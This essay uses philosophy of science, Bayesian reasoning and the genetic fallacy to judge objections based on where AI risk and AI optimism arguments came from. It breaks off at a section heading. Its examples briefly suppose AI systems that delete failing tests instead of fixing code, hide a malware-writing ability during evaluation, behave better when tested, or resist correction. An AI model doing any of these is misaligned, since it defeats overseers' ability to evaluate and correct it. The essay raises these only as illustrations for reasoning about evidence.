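# Judging AI risk and AI optimism arguments by how they were made: discovery, justification and the genetic fallacy

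## How an idea arises and what supports it

Philosophers of science distinguish between how a person came to hold an idea and the reasons to think it true. This distinction is relevant to the debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), in which people on each side accuse the other of choosing their conclusion first and building the arguments for it afterwards.

Suppose someone reads an essay whose author argues that advanced AI will probably escape human control. She checks the premises and the reasoning, finds no mistake, and accepts the conclusion. Weeks later, she reads an interview in which the author mentions having been sure of that conclusion for ten years and having found the argument only last spring. The interview does not change whether the premises are true. Many people in her position would still feel less sure of the conclusion, but it is not obvious whether they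 should, or by how much.

The essay is a conclusion-first argument, one built to defend a conclusion the writer had already settled on. A critic who dismisses it for that reason is making a charge about origins, the accusation that a belief or argument comes from a source or motive unconnected with its truth. People who fear a catastrophe make this charge against engineers whose income depends on AI. Their opponents make it against writers who they think took their fears from science fiction. The charge also came up in a 2026 dispute over AI companies' warnings.

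An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or permanent loss of human control. For example, someone might argue that developers are trying to build systems that plan better than people do, but that their training methods do not reliably give a system the goals they intended. A capable planner with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, since correction would keep it from reaching them, so people may permanently lose control of such a system. An AI optimism argument is an argument that such a catastrophe is unlikely or that advanced AI will be good on balance. For example, someone might argue that developers will probably correct dangerous tendencies in time because they can test and retrain a system as often as they like, customers drop products that ignore their instructions, and most faults show up in weak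 systems before anyone has built strong ones. Either argument is sound if its premises are true and its steps support the conclusion as strongly as its author claims.

### Kekulé's daydream

The usual example of the difference between an idea's origin and its support comes from chemistry. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, the chemist August Kekulé described how he had arrived at the structure of benzene. He said he was dozing by the fire in Ghent when he saw atoms moving in long rows, twisting like snakes, and one of the snakes seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out what would follow if benzene's carbon atoms formed a closed chain. The historian of chemistry Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, dates the episode to early 1862, if it happened as Kekulé told it. Kekulé's first paper on benzene's structure, published in January 1865, did not mention the episode.

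Under the bonding rules of the time, a chemist could draw more than 200 arrangements of benzene's twelve atoms, so proposing a structure was much easier than defending one. Kekulé defended his with counts of isomers, which are compounds made of the same atoms in different arrangements. If benzene is a symmetrical ring, replacing one hydrogen with another atom should give a single product, because all six positions are alike. Replacing two should give three products, because the new atoms can be side by side, separated by one position, or opposite each other. By 1864 chemists were finding roughly these numbers of products. They had also established that no compound of the benzene family had fewer than six carbon atoms.

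In 1862 chemists thought, based on published reports, that benzene came in two forms and that a related compound with five carbons existed. Rocke judges that a ring hypothesis could not have survived those reports, which several chemists showed to be mistaken in 1863 and 1864. So if Kekulé remembered correctly, he had his answer about two years before anyone could have justified it. That comes close to a conclusion-first argument, although he seems to have held the idea loosely, since his draft lay among his papers for nearly a year. In the same speech, quoted by Hafner (1979) in *August Kekulé*, he urged chemists to learn to dream but to keep their dreams from the public until they had examined them awake.

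His motives were mixed as well. He had to cover these compounds next in his textbook, the dye industry was making them valuable, and a rival paper of August 1864 made him fear that someone else would explain them first. In a gloomy mood, he told a friend that he was about to send off a "swindle" on the subject. Some scholars now doubt that the daydream happened, and one has called Kekulé a fraud who invented it to claim priority. Rocke believes him, partly because nobody in 1890 was contesting his priority. The dispute doesn't affect the chemistry, since the isomer counts are the same either way.

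The theory did have a weakness. If single and double bonds alternate around the ring, two neighbouring positions could be joined by either kind, which suggests two slightly different compounds where chemists could find only one. To fix this, Kekulé proposed in 1872 that the bonds rapidly change places. The objection came from the chemistry, and investigating his evening in Ghent would not have revealed it.

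The Kekulé example favors setting origins aside, because a chemist with a laboratory could check the counts without trusting Kekulé about anything. A reader of the essay on AI is often less able to check its premises, because some are forecasts and others rest on the author's own selection of cases.

### Reichenbach's two contexts

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher writing in exile, gave the two sides of the distinction their current names. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he observed that real thinking, even in great scientists, is vague, skips steps and rarely follows logical order. A theory of knowledge that copied it faithfully could never be logically complete. He therefore left the actual course of thought to psychology. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, would study a "logical substitute" for it, an orderly chain of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the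 same result. He called this substitute a "rational reconstruction", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He compared the difference to the one between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public.

Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification. In the sense that matters for judging arguments, the context of discovery is how an idea or argument actually came about, including its causes and motives. The context of justification is what supports the idea, whatever its history.

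In *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, Aufrecht (2018) finds from a close reading that Reichenbach required a rational reconstruction to correspond to the thinker's own reasoning, not to improve on it. A logical error in the original therefore has to stay in, where it will be easier to see. Judging the reconstruction is a separate job, which Reichenbach called the critical task. Our reader should therefore first write out the essay's argument in order, adding the premises its author took for granted and leaving out the anecdotes, and only then ask whether it holds. If she repairs a bad step along the way, she will be assessing her own argument, which may be worth doing but won't tell her whether the author's argument holds.

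The idea behind the distinction is older than its name and was once controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton thought that reaching a claim by a proper method also helped to prove it. Christiaan Huygens thought that investigators establish a claim by comparing its consequences with what they observe. As that approach spread in the nineteenth century, so did the view that an idea's merit does not depend on how somebody arrived at it. That view is a philosophical position with rivals, so anyone who relies on it in an argument about AI should offer some defence of it.

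### Several distinctions under one name

Schiemann complains in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts* that Reichenbach introduced his two terms almost in passing, and later writers gave them different meanings. In 1987 the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene counted seven versions of the distinction, which Aufrecht (2010) lists in *Values in Science*. Three of them matter most for objections to how an argument arose.

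One reading treats discovery and justification as successive activities, in which a scientist thinks of a hypothesis and then tests it. A second assigns them to different disciplines, with history, psychology and sociology studying how scientists get their ideas and philosophy studying whether the ideas are any good. Reichenbach encouraged this second reading when he wrote in 1951 that there could be no "discovery machine" to take over the creative work of a genius. Arabatzis (2006), in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, quotes the remark as typical of the older view. The third reading separates the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether the claim is justified. Hoyningen-Huene thought that this contrast between describing what happened and evaluating a claim was the core of the distinction, and that nobody had ever attacked it.

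Aufrecht doubts that Hoyningen-Huene's simpler version of the distinction is the core of what Reichenbach meant, since both of Reichenbach's contexts are primarily descriptions, one of the scientist's actual thinking and the other of the same thinking tidied up. She seems to be right about the text. But she also allows that the simpler version can be useful, and it is the one a reader needs after learning something awkward about an author.

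The main criticism of the distinction is that scientists generate and test ideas together. Part of the case for this depends on the meaning of "discovery". Dupuis-Mc Donald (2017), in *La distinction du contexte de découverte et du contexte de justification*, sets out the philosopher Carl Kordig's argument that a real discovery is well established, whatever is well established is justified, and so there is no discovery without justification. Arabatzis similarly treats "discovery" as a word for success. Nobody says that chemists discovered phlogiston, the substance that burning materials were once supposed to release, because it doesn't exist. This is a fair point about the word, but it does little to weaken the distinction, since one can speak of generating an idea instead. Arabatzis himself grants that the way a hypothesis first arose can differ from the final form of its justification.

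The historical part of the criticism is harder to answer. Aufrecht describes Friedrich Steinle's study of Charles Dufay, who worked out in the eighteenth century that there are two kinds of electricity. Dufay varied the conditions of his experiments systematically and developed the concepts he needed as he went along, rather than finishing an idea and then testing it. Steinle concludes that as long as the concepts are still open to revision, one cannot neatly separate the validity of a result from its history. People who make arguments about AI are often still settling what "goal" or "control" should mean when applied to a machine. To understand a premise, a reader may therefore have to know what problem its author was trying to solve.

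Kathleen Okruhlik, whose work Aufrecht also discusses, raises a different difficulty. Scientists choose among the theories that somebody has proposed, rather than comparing a single theory directly with nature. If all of those theories share a bias, even a perfectly fair test will select a biased one. Her example is research into differences in spatial ability. Rival theories attributed the differences to hormones or to the organisation of the brain, but all of them assumed that men have more of the ability and that the cause is biological. Testing each theory fairly would not remove the bias they shared, and noticing that bias requires looking at where the theories came from.

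These criticisms refute the reading in terms of time, and they make a strict division between disciplines look artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement today that philosophical and empirical studies of discovery are compatible. But how an idea arose and whether it is supported are still different questions. Dufay's ideas and tests developed together, yet one can ask at any stage how he came to think there were two electricities and, separately, whether his results supported it. Schiemann makes the same point in the older terms of genesis and validity, saying that someone can ask about an idea's validity at every stage of its growth.

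How an idea arose and what supports it are different questions, but the answer to one can help with the other. Schiemann says explicitly that separating genesis from validity does not rule out using facts about an idea's origin to answer a question about its validity. People often do this in ordinary life, as when they ask a witness where she was standing to help judge her testimony. In 1980, Harvey Siegel came close to denying that origins can ever help in this way. As Dupuis-Mc Donald reports his view, it makes no difference to a claim's standing that somebody hit on it in a dream or a hallucination, and more generally, nothing about how an idea arose is relevant to evaluating it. This is persuasive for dreams, but the general rule goes well beyond the distinction it is meant to explain.

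### The genetic fallacy

Logicians had a name for one way of confusing the two questions before Reichenbach published his book. In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler, reviewing Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* in *The Nation*, complained that Durant committed "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" throughout, which he described as "the substitution of psychology for logic". *The Oxford Companion to Philosophy* traces the present term, genetic fallacy, to a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. "Genetic" here refers to genesis, not heredity.

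The genetic fallacy is treating the origin of a claim as if it settled whether the claim is true or supported. People can commit it when they reject a claim or when they accept one. Aufrecht mentions that a kind of sun worship inspired Johannes Kepler to put the sun at the centre, and that Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist, wanted to feed the masses when he developed his methods for growing wheat. Kepler's planetary orbits held up and Lysenko's methods failed. Rejecting Kepler's astronomy because of the sun worship would be the same mistake as accepting Lysenko's agronomy because of his good intentions.

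The word "settled" is important in this definition. The reader who dismisses the essay because she learns about the author's ten years of certainty commits the fallacy. If she only becomes somewhat less confident in it, she may or may not be making a mistake, and she can't tell which from the definition alone.

### Prior probability and likelihood ratio

Numbers make "somewhat less confident" easier to discuss, and two notions from probability theory are enough for the purpose. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable a person thinks it before she makes some new observation. The likelihood ratio of the observation is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. To update, she writes her prior as odds and multiplies:

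new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The hypothesis is that the essay's argument is sound. From experience, the reader thinks about one in five essays of this sort has a sound argument, so her prior probability is 20% and her prior odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. She sends the essay to a specialist, who looks for an error and finds none. The specialist passes 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones, because some errors are hard to spot. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 90% divided by 30%, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives new odds of 3 to 4, so the probability that the argument is sound rises from 20% to 3/7, or about 43%.

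Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such essays, 20 are sound, and the specialist passes 18 of them. The other 80 are unsound, and he passes 24 of those. That makes 42 passes, of which 18, or about 43%, are sound. The share is this low, even though he recognises nine sound arguments out of ten, because unsound essays were four times as common to begin with and he passes 30% of them. If he passed 90% of the unsound essays too, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and his approval would give the reader no reason to change her initial estimate of 20%.

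The same formula works for a fact about origins, such as that the author held the conclusion long before finding the argument. Applied to this fact, Siegel's position is that the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that sound and unsound arguments are equally likely to have started from the conclusion. Someone who commits the genetic fallacy by rejecting the essay for this reason behaves as if the ratio were 0, which would require that no sound argument ever began that way. The ratio could also be between 0 and 1. If 30% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones started from the conclusion, it would be one half, and the reader's original odds of 1 to 4 would become 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. I made up these percentages as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones for arguments about AI. The 11% is only the probability that this particular argument is sound, not the probability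 that advanced AI will escape human control, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

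## What a charge about origins can and cannot show

Charges about origins are often too vague to assess. A reader needs to know what the critic is targeting, what origin the critic alleges, and what the critic concludes from it. When a critic says that people only believe AI risk arguments because they read too much science fiction, the alleged origin is clear, but the target could be any of four things.

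| Target | The charge restated | What would make it a good objection |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | AI will not cause a catastrophe, because the idea that it will came from science fiction | Evidence that science fiction is more likely to contain this idea if it is false than if it is true |
| An argument | The essay's argument is unsound, because its author took the conclusion from a novel | Evidence that arguments with this history are more often unsound than others |
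| One person's belief | The author has no good reason for the belief, because a novel produced it | Evidence that the author has no other support for it |
| Many people's agreement | The worry of so many researchers is weak evidence, because they all read the same novels | Evidence that the novels would have worried them whether or not AI was dangerous |

The verdict varies too. A critic may mean that the target is false, that nobody has supported it, that it is a little less likely than it looked, or only that someone should check it. The usual mistake is to defend a charge against one target and then announce a verdict on another. If shared reading explains why so many researchers are worried, a survey of researchers is poor evidence of danger. But the danger may still be real, and the explanation doesn't weaken an essay that never mentions the survey.

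### Who gains from a warning

Critics often support a charge about a claim's origins by pointing to the claim's effects. For example, a company warns that its product could be dangerous, investors conclude that the product must be powerful, and the company's value rises. This doesn't show that the company gave the warning to raise its value. To show that, a critic has to establish that the warning produced the gain, that the company expected it to, and that this expectation led to the warning.

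The best-known argument about the effects of warnings about AI is that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased systems and misinformation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument. Its supporters claim that such talk brings AI more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, shifts companies' public statements towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

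They accept that investment has grown, with funding for generative AI rising almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. But they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They also note that many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk were academics and others who did not share the executives' financial interests, and that tobacco and energy executives typically played dangers down. Some of their evidence is thin, just a few laws and company announcements from around 2024, and they concede that some distraction is possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, so their examples, which are public, are worth checking.

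The dispute about distraction concerns the consequences of talking about a danger. Settling it would not show whether the danger is real, because people can talk too much about a real danger. It also would not show why a given speaker gave a warning, so the charge that companies issue warnings as marketing needs separate evidence.

### Klement's argument schemes

*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) sets out eight forms of argument that judge a belief by its origin, or by a claim about its origin, without committing a fallacy. Klement's examples range from a cat on a mat to the historical truth of Christianity, but all eight forms can also occur in arguments about AI.

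The simplest argument from a belief's origin to its truth is that the fact itself caused the belief. If an engineer believes that a coding model deleted some failing tests instead of repairing the program, and she believes it because she watched the deletion happen, her belief must be true. The argument is valid but not much use, because nobody can know that the deletion caused her belief without already knowing that the deletion happened.

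In a more useful form, a reliable process produced the belief. Suppose the engineer didn't watch the deletion, but a monitoring program flagged it, and 95 of the program's last 100 flags were correct. Her belief is probably true. Klement also allows a chain that starts from some other fact, provided that fact makes the belief likely to be true. For example, the engineer might believe her company will release a model this month because she saw colleagues finishing its public documentation, and a release usually follows.

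The corresponding arguments against a belief are harder to find. One requires the belief to have been caused by a contrary fact, as when mirrors make a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it. Suppose an evaluator concludes from a failed test that a model cannot write malware, but the model failed because it can write malware and its training had rewarded it for concealing the ability. The ability then helped to cause her belief, so her belief is false. The other argument requires a source that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement's example is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. A commentator who always contradicts a careful team of AI testers would be another such source.

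People usually can't be certain what caused a belief, so they infer the cause by asking what would best explain it. Klement describes two further forms of argument that rely on this inference and treat the existence of a belief as evidence that it is true. In the first, the best explanation for the belief is that it is true. If engineers at several companies independently conclude that models behave better when they detect a test, the best explanation may be that models do behave better then. In the second, the best explanation is that a reliable process produced the belief. Someone might argue that many AI researchers expect serious danger because they have studied these systems, and that people who study a subject tend to get it right. An optimist can argue in the same way from the engineers who expect no catastrophe.

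In Klement's last form, someone answers arguments like these two by showing that the proposed explanation is not the best one. If people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, a survey of that field would find a lot of fear whatever the facts were. Similarly, we should expect engineers at AI companies to be calm if people who expect a disaster refuse to work there. Remarks about somebody's income, upbringing or reading don't show that the beliefs are false. They are relevant here, even though they look like the textbook fallacy, because the person under attack has offered people's beliefs as evidence.

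A charge about origins therefore applies most naturally to the agreement of many people. An essay that sets out premises and steps doesn't appeal to anybody's agreement, so Klement's reply doesn't apply to its argument, but it can apply to the reader's trust in the author. Klement imagines a mathematician who has just finished a long and surprising proof and reassures herself that she rarely makes mistakes. She should be less reassured if someone reminds her that she wrote it under great stress or pressure to publish. The proof is no better or worse than before, but her record under normal conditions is no longer a good guide to whether it is correct.

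Most stock examples of the genetic fallacy remain fallacies on Klement's account. A politician may support gun control only because she learned from a study that voters wanted it, and her policy could still be right. If she had lost donations by supporting it, people might admire her courage, but her courage wouldn't make the policy right. Similarly, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His resignation is evidence that he means what he says, but one has to look at his reasons to learn whether he is right.

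### Why a bad source rarely shows a belief false

Klement distinguishes unreliable sources from "anti-reliable" ones, which are likely to lead to false beliefs. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is unreliable, but it is right about half the time. Wishful thinking is similar, since people's wishes sometimes come true. Learning that a belief came from a source like this may show that the believer had no good reason for it, but it gives no reason to think the belief is false.

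"Wrong more often than right" is a good test for yes-or-no questions where both answers start out equally likely, but it can mislead when a claim is very specific. Suppose a novelist writes that in 2031 an AI system will seize a country's power grid and hold its government to ransom, and a reader would have given this a probability of 1 in 1,000 before opening the book. The novelist chose the plot because it was exciting, and would have been just as likely to choose it whether or not it will come true. If she wrote a thousand plots of this kind, about 999 would fail to come true, so she would be wrong far more often than right. But the likelihood ratio is 1, so the reader should stay at 1 in 1,000. The event was already improbable, and its appearance in a novel does not make it less likely.

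Klement counts trusting an astrologer's very detailed predictions as an anti-reliable way of forming beliefs, since such predictions nearly always fail. But a source counts against a claim only if it was more likely to produce that claim if the claim is false than if it is true. By this test, the likelihood ratio, the astrologer's predictions are uninformative. Science fiction might count against the futures it depicts if writers avoided plausible ones because they were dull, but a critic would have to show that they do. Without such evidence, a reader who became more afraid of AI because of a vivid film should return to the estimate she had before seeing it, but has no reason to go lower.

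### McBrayer's fuel gauge

Epistemologists distinguish undercutting a belief, which means returning to an earlier estimate, from rebutting it, which means going below that estimate. Undercutting removes a reason for holding the belief but doesn't by itself give a reason to think it false, as rebutting does. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, argues that whether a belief's history can undercut or rebut it depends on whether the history contains the believer's evidence.

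His example is a driver who believes her tank is full because the gauge reads "full". Her look at the gauge both causes her belief and is her evidence for it. A friend then checks the gauge. If he finds that it works well, her evidence becomes stronger. If he finds that someone has cut the wire between the tank and the gauge, so that the needle moves freely, he undercuts her belief, and she should suspend judgement. If he finds that the factory fitted the float the wrong way round, so that an empty tank reads "full", he both undercuts and rebuts her belief.

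Suppose the tank is either full or empty, and the driver thought each equally likely before looking at the gauge. She assumed the gauge reads "full" for 90% of full tanks and 10% of empty ones, a likelihood ratio of 9, so a "full" reading raised her confidence that the tank was full from 50% to 90%.

| What the friend finds | "Full" reading if the tank is full | "Full" reading if the tank is empty | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the tank is full |
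|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge is better than she assumed | 99% | 1% | 99 | 99% |
| The wire is cut | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| The float is reversed | 1% | 99% | 1/99 | 1% |

Learning that the wire was cut returns her to 50%, where she was before she looked at the gauge. Only learning that the float was reversed takes her below 50%. The evaluator whose model concealed its skill at writing malware was in effect reading a gauge with a reversed float. Most charges about origins in the AI debate, if true, are more like the cut wire.

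McBrayer holds that the history of a belief cannot undercut it when the evidence is not part of that history, because the history then contains no reason to remove. His example is Kekulé's daydream, since the chemist's evidence was in the laboratory. Such a history can still support a belief if the source tends to be right, or rebut it if the source tends to be wrong. If the source has no connection with the truth, McBrayer says, learning about it has no effect.

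McBrayer doesn't quite keep to this last rule. He borrows a thought experiment in which you learn that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The pill has no connection with the truth and nobody would offer it as evidence, so by the rule the discovery should change nothing. Yet he says that someone who had never studied the battle should become sceptical until she looks it up, while a historian has little to worry about. I think he is right about both people, and Klement's work explains why. People usually treat their own confident belief as a sign that they once learned it somewhere reliable. Klement gives the example of being sure where the next Olympics will be without remembering who told you. Learning about the pill undercuts this unspoken reason, and the non-historian had no other reason for her belief.

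Whether the author's history matters to a reader of the essay therefore depends on what the reader is relying on. If she has checked each premise herself, her evidence doesn't include the author's history, so that history cannot undercut her belief. If she has taken the author's word that a dozen examples of misbehaving AI systems are typical, anything that shows how the author picks examples is relevant to that premise.

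### Is there a genetic fallacy?

McBrayer also claims that the genetic fallacy does not exist. He takes people who speak of the fallacy to mean that a belief's origin is never relevant to whether the belief is true or reasonable. He replies that if you draw a marble from an urn without looking and then learn that 90% of the marbles in the urn are white, you have good reason to think yours is white. Likewise, learning that a belief came from a source that is right 90% of the time gives you good reason to think the belief is true.

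This refutes the rule that origins never matter, which Harvey Siegel came close to holding, but not the narrower idea that a claim's origin cannot settle whether it is true or supported. In McBrayer's example, you then open your hand and see that the marble is black. What you see outweighs what you knew about the urn, and it would be a mistake to keep insisting that the marble is white because of where it came from. "Genetic fallacy" is a reasonable name for that mistake, and Klement keeps the name even though he defends many arguments from origins.

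It is also hard to decide which class of beliefs to use when judging whether a belief came from a reliable source. McBrayer discusses a supposed mental mechanism that makes people quick to detect other agents, as when they hear rustling in the bushes. Some psychologists trace belief in gods to it. The mechanism looks reliable if one counts all the times it correctly detected another person, but unreliable if one counts only beliefs in fairies, goblins and trolls. Similarly, a researcher's warning about AI could count as a specialist's judgement about her own field, which is often right, or as a prediction of the end of the world. All such predictions have failed so far, though if one had come true, nobody would be left to record it. An engineer's reassurance could count as expert testimony or as a manufacturer vouching for a product. There is no accepted rule for choosing the right class,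 so a critic can easily choose the one that gives the verdict he wanted.

### Bulverism and the trauma exchange

In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis coined the term Bulverism for a particularly common misuse of origins, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and explains how he came to be wrong, without refuting him. Lewis named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who learned the method at the age of five. He heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father only said so because he was a man. Lewis complained that every side in a dispute could use Bulverism against every other.

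Lewis's remedy was to check first and explain afterwards. If a man says he has a large balance at the bank, we have to add up the figures to find out whether he does, and studying his wishes won't tell us. If he is wrong, it may then be interesting to ask whether wishful thinking misled him. This is good advice when someone can do the sum. It is less complete for an argument about AI that rests partly on the author's forecasts or choice of examples, because readers have to take some of the inputs on trust. Bulverism is still a mistake there, since the Bulverist assumes the error he needs to establish.

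On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and the dangers of AI, one writer suggested that many very intelligent people carry trauma from before they could speak, and that it affects how they see all of reality, including their expectation of an AI catastrophe. A commenter found this too much like Bulverism. The writer denied it, and hoped to name signs that people could later use to check whether the theory was roughly right.

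That is a partial answer, since a Bulverist offers no test. But testing whether trauma causes people to fear AI does not test whether AI is dangerous, and both could be true. If the trauma theory were true, it would be a reason to give less weight to the alarm of the people it describes, because they would be alarmed whether or not AI was dangerous. It would not reveal an error in any argument they had published.

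A further commenter made this point about *AI 2027*, a published scenario of how AI might develop, whose readers may conclude that a takeover by 2030 is plausible. The commenter observed that people outside LessWrong also expect such dangers, and that their argument cannot become wrong because a traumatised group makes it too. The commenter also objected to the suggestion that these people are unable to judge the argument for themselves, which seems to me the more serious problem. If trauma prevents someone from assessing the case for danger, then any defence she gives of it counts as another symptom, and she has no way to reply. An opponent could dismiss an optimist's arguments in the same way by diagnosing denial.

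### Eugenics and the pursuit of AGI

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a more scholarly charge about origins in a paper on why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform more or less any intellectual task. They traced the goal to eugenics, the project of improving the human population by influencing who has children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) notes that the word literally means "good birth" but calls to mind forced sterilisation and the Nazi mass murders. Any connection with eugenics is therefore damaging even before someone explains it.

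*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the history that Gebru and Torres give. Eugenicists in the tradition of Francis Galton wanted to change the population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. A second wave of eugenics began once genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres think this wave is exemplified by seven outlooks, which they call TESCREAL after their initials: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to enhanced or artificial minds, in some versions spreading through space. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning, effective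 altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists think that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In a conversation with Torres, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had expected the link between eugenics and AGI to be roundabout and was surprised to find it direct. Her example was Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote what she described as the first book on AGI and also wrote a Cosmist manifesto. According to her, he wants AGI so that it can be used to create beings that are no longer human.

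At its strongest, the argument relies on more than ancestry. In the paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test whether AGI is safe, because it has no defined purpose. They then ask why so many people treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal, and offer the history as the answer. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, adds on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the old eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and result in systems that harm marginalised groups, while companies use the language of safety to evade accountability.

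Lewis could hardly object to this order, since Gebru and Torres first argue that the goal is a mistake and only then explain why people make it. But the engineering argument then has to succeed without help from the history, including the part about Galton. It is a serious argument, because no list of tests covers uses that nobody thought of. An opponent could reply that computers have no single purpose either, and that people make them safe enough by testing and restricting them in each setting.

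The history can support some of the other conclusions. If people in the field inherited the goal of AGI without examining it, its popularity is poor evidence that it is worth pursuing. Klement gives this reply to an argument from agreement. A person's current motives also help to predict what they will do. Someone who hopes that machines will replace humanity may accept risks to humanity that others would not. This applies only to people who have that motive, and Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres grant that not everyone working on AGI shares these views.

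The history is a reason to investigate the claim about prejudice, but the evidence has to come from the present. Torres offers some, saying that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his writing on race and intelligence. That is evidence about those longtermists, but showing that their attitudes result in harmful systems would require examining the systems and ruling out other causes, such as training data that would be just as skewed if the developers had no such views.

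The history cannot show whether an AI catastrophe is likely. Torres describes two camps within the TESCREAL movement, accelerationists and doomers, who want much the same future but disagree about the probability that AGI will kill everyone. If both camps descend from eugenics, their shared descent cannot show which of them is right about that probability.

In *TESCREAL*, a later summary for a reference work, Torres says that the race to build AGI emerged to fulfil a mission of realising utopia, and recommends the framework because it addresses root causes rather than consequences for society. But companies might also pursue AGI because customers would pay a great deal for a system that can do any job. Ideals could explain why the founders opened the first laboratories, while so much money may have followed after 2022 because investors expected a profit. The two explanations call for different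 remedies, since discrediting transhumanism would do little to stop investors who have never heard of it.

Several replies reject the inference from ancestry to guilt. In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls it the genetic fallacy and argues that eugenicist ancestors don't make a movement eugenicist, any more than a eugenicist great-great-grandfather makes a person one. The blogger adds that the political philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, yet nobody rejects every idea that stems from his work. This refutes the inference from descent alone, but it doesn't address Torres's evidence about present attitudes. The blogger also answers someone who traced fears of AI to science fiction by saying that they come from many smart people thinking about where AI is going. That is also an argument from origins, though a favourable one, and it needs a reason to think that smart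 people get this subject right.

Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, replies mainly to a later article by Torres but also discusses the TESCREAL grouping. He accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that what is true of a group's members is true of the whole group. He also objects that the label "eugenics" makes opponents sound reprehensible before anyone has explained what it means in their case. He gives his own case as an example. When writing about "digital eugenics", a term Torres has used for the wish to do away with biology altogether, Torres cited a paper that Vilaça had co-written. Vilaça says the paper only considered what people might preserve of human value if extinction were already unavoidable. He has an obvious interest in clearing his name, but anyone can check his claim by reading the paper.

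A similar shift of meaning affects the larger argument. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal" eugenics, supposedly different from the authoritarian programmes of the twentieth century, but doubts that it would stay liberal in practice. That is a prediction about what transhumanists would do, and a critic has to argue for it separately. Applying the word "eugenics" to people who want to leave such choices to individuals does not make them guilty of the wrongs of forced sterilisation.

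Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* attacks the grouping and does not discuss the eugenics history. Brennan grants that the grouping can help outsiders notice assumptions people in Silicon Valley share. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to wipe out humanity, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume AI will largely determine the future. A medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But shared assumptions do not make one ideology, and Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction within 30 years.

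Brennan's essay also makes a charge about origins, ending with the claim that Torres's critique comes from a complete rejection of technological progress. Brennan cites passages in which Torres calls for an end to innovation and economic growth, but allows that Torres may have put the point more strongly than they meant it. If the charge is true, it may explain why Torres finds the history of eugenics so telling, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can test a system that has no defined purpose.

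## Finding out whether the conclusion came first

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Bottom Line" describes a hired advocate who writes his conclusion at the bottom of a page and only then looks for reasons to put above it. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked what evidence would show a reader that an author had worked in this order. He noted that newspapers and academic journals do little to pass on such evidence, so either it is hard to get or few readers want it.

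One reply suggested checking the author's record of accuracy, her incentives, and whether a sample of her evidence is typical. These checks help a reader decide how far to trust her, but they reveal little about the order in which she worked. An author can also start with a tentative conclusion and revise it. Suppose she starts out expecting a 65% chance of catastrophe, a fair reading of the evidence supports 45%, and she publishes 55%. Her starting point biased the result, but the evidence also moved her, so her argument is only partly conclusion-first.

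A sign that someone started from the conclusion is useful only if it is less common among people who let the evidence decide than among people who don't. Critics often skip this comparison. They find that an opponent has believed something for years, or never mentions the other side, and don't ask how often the same is true of people who let the evidence decide.

### One-sided writing and ignored refutations

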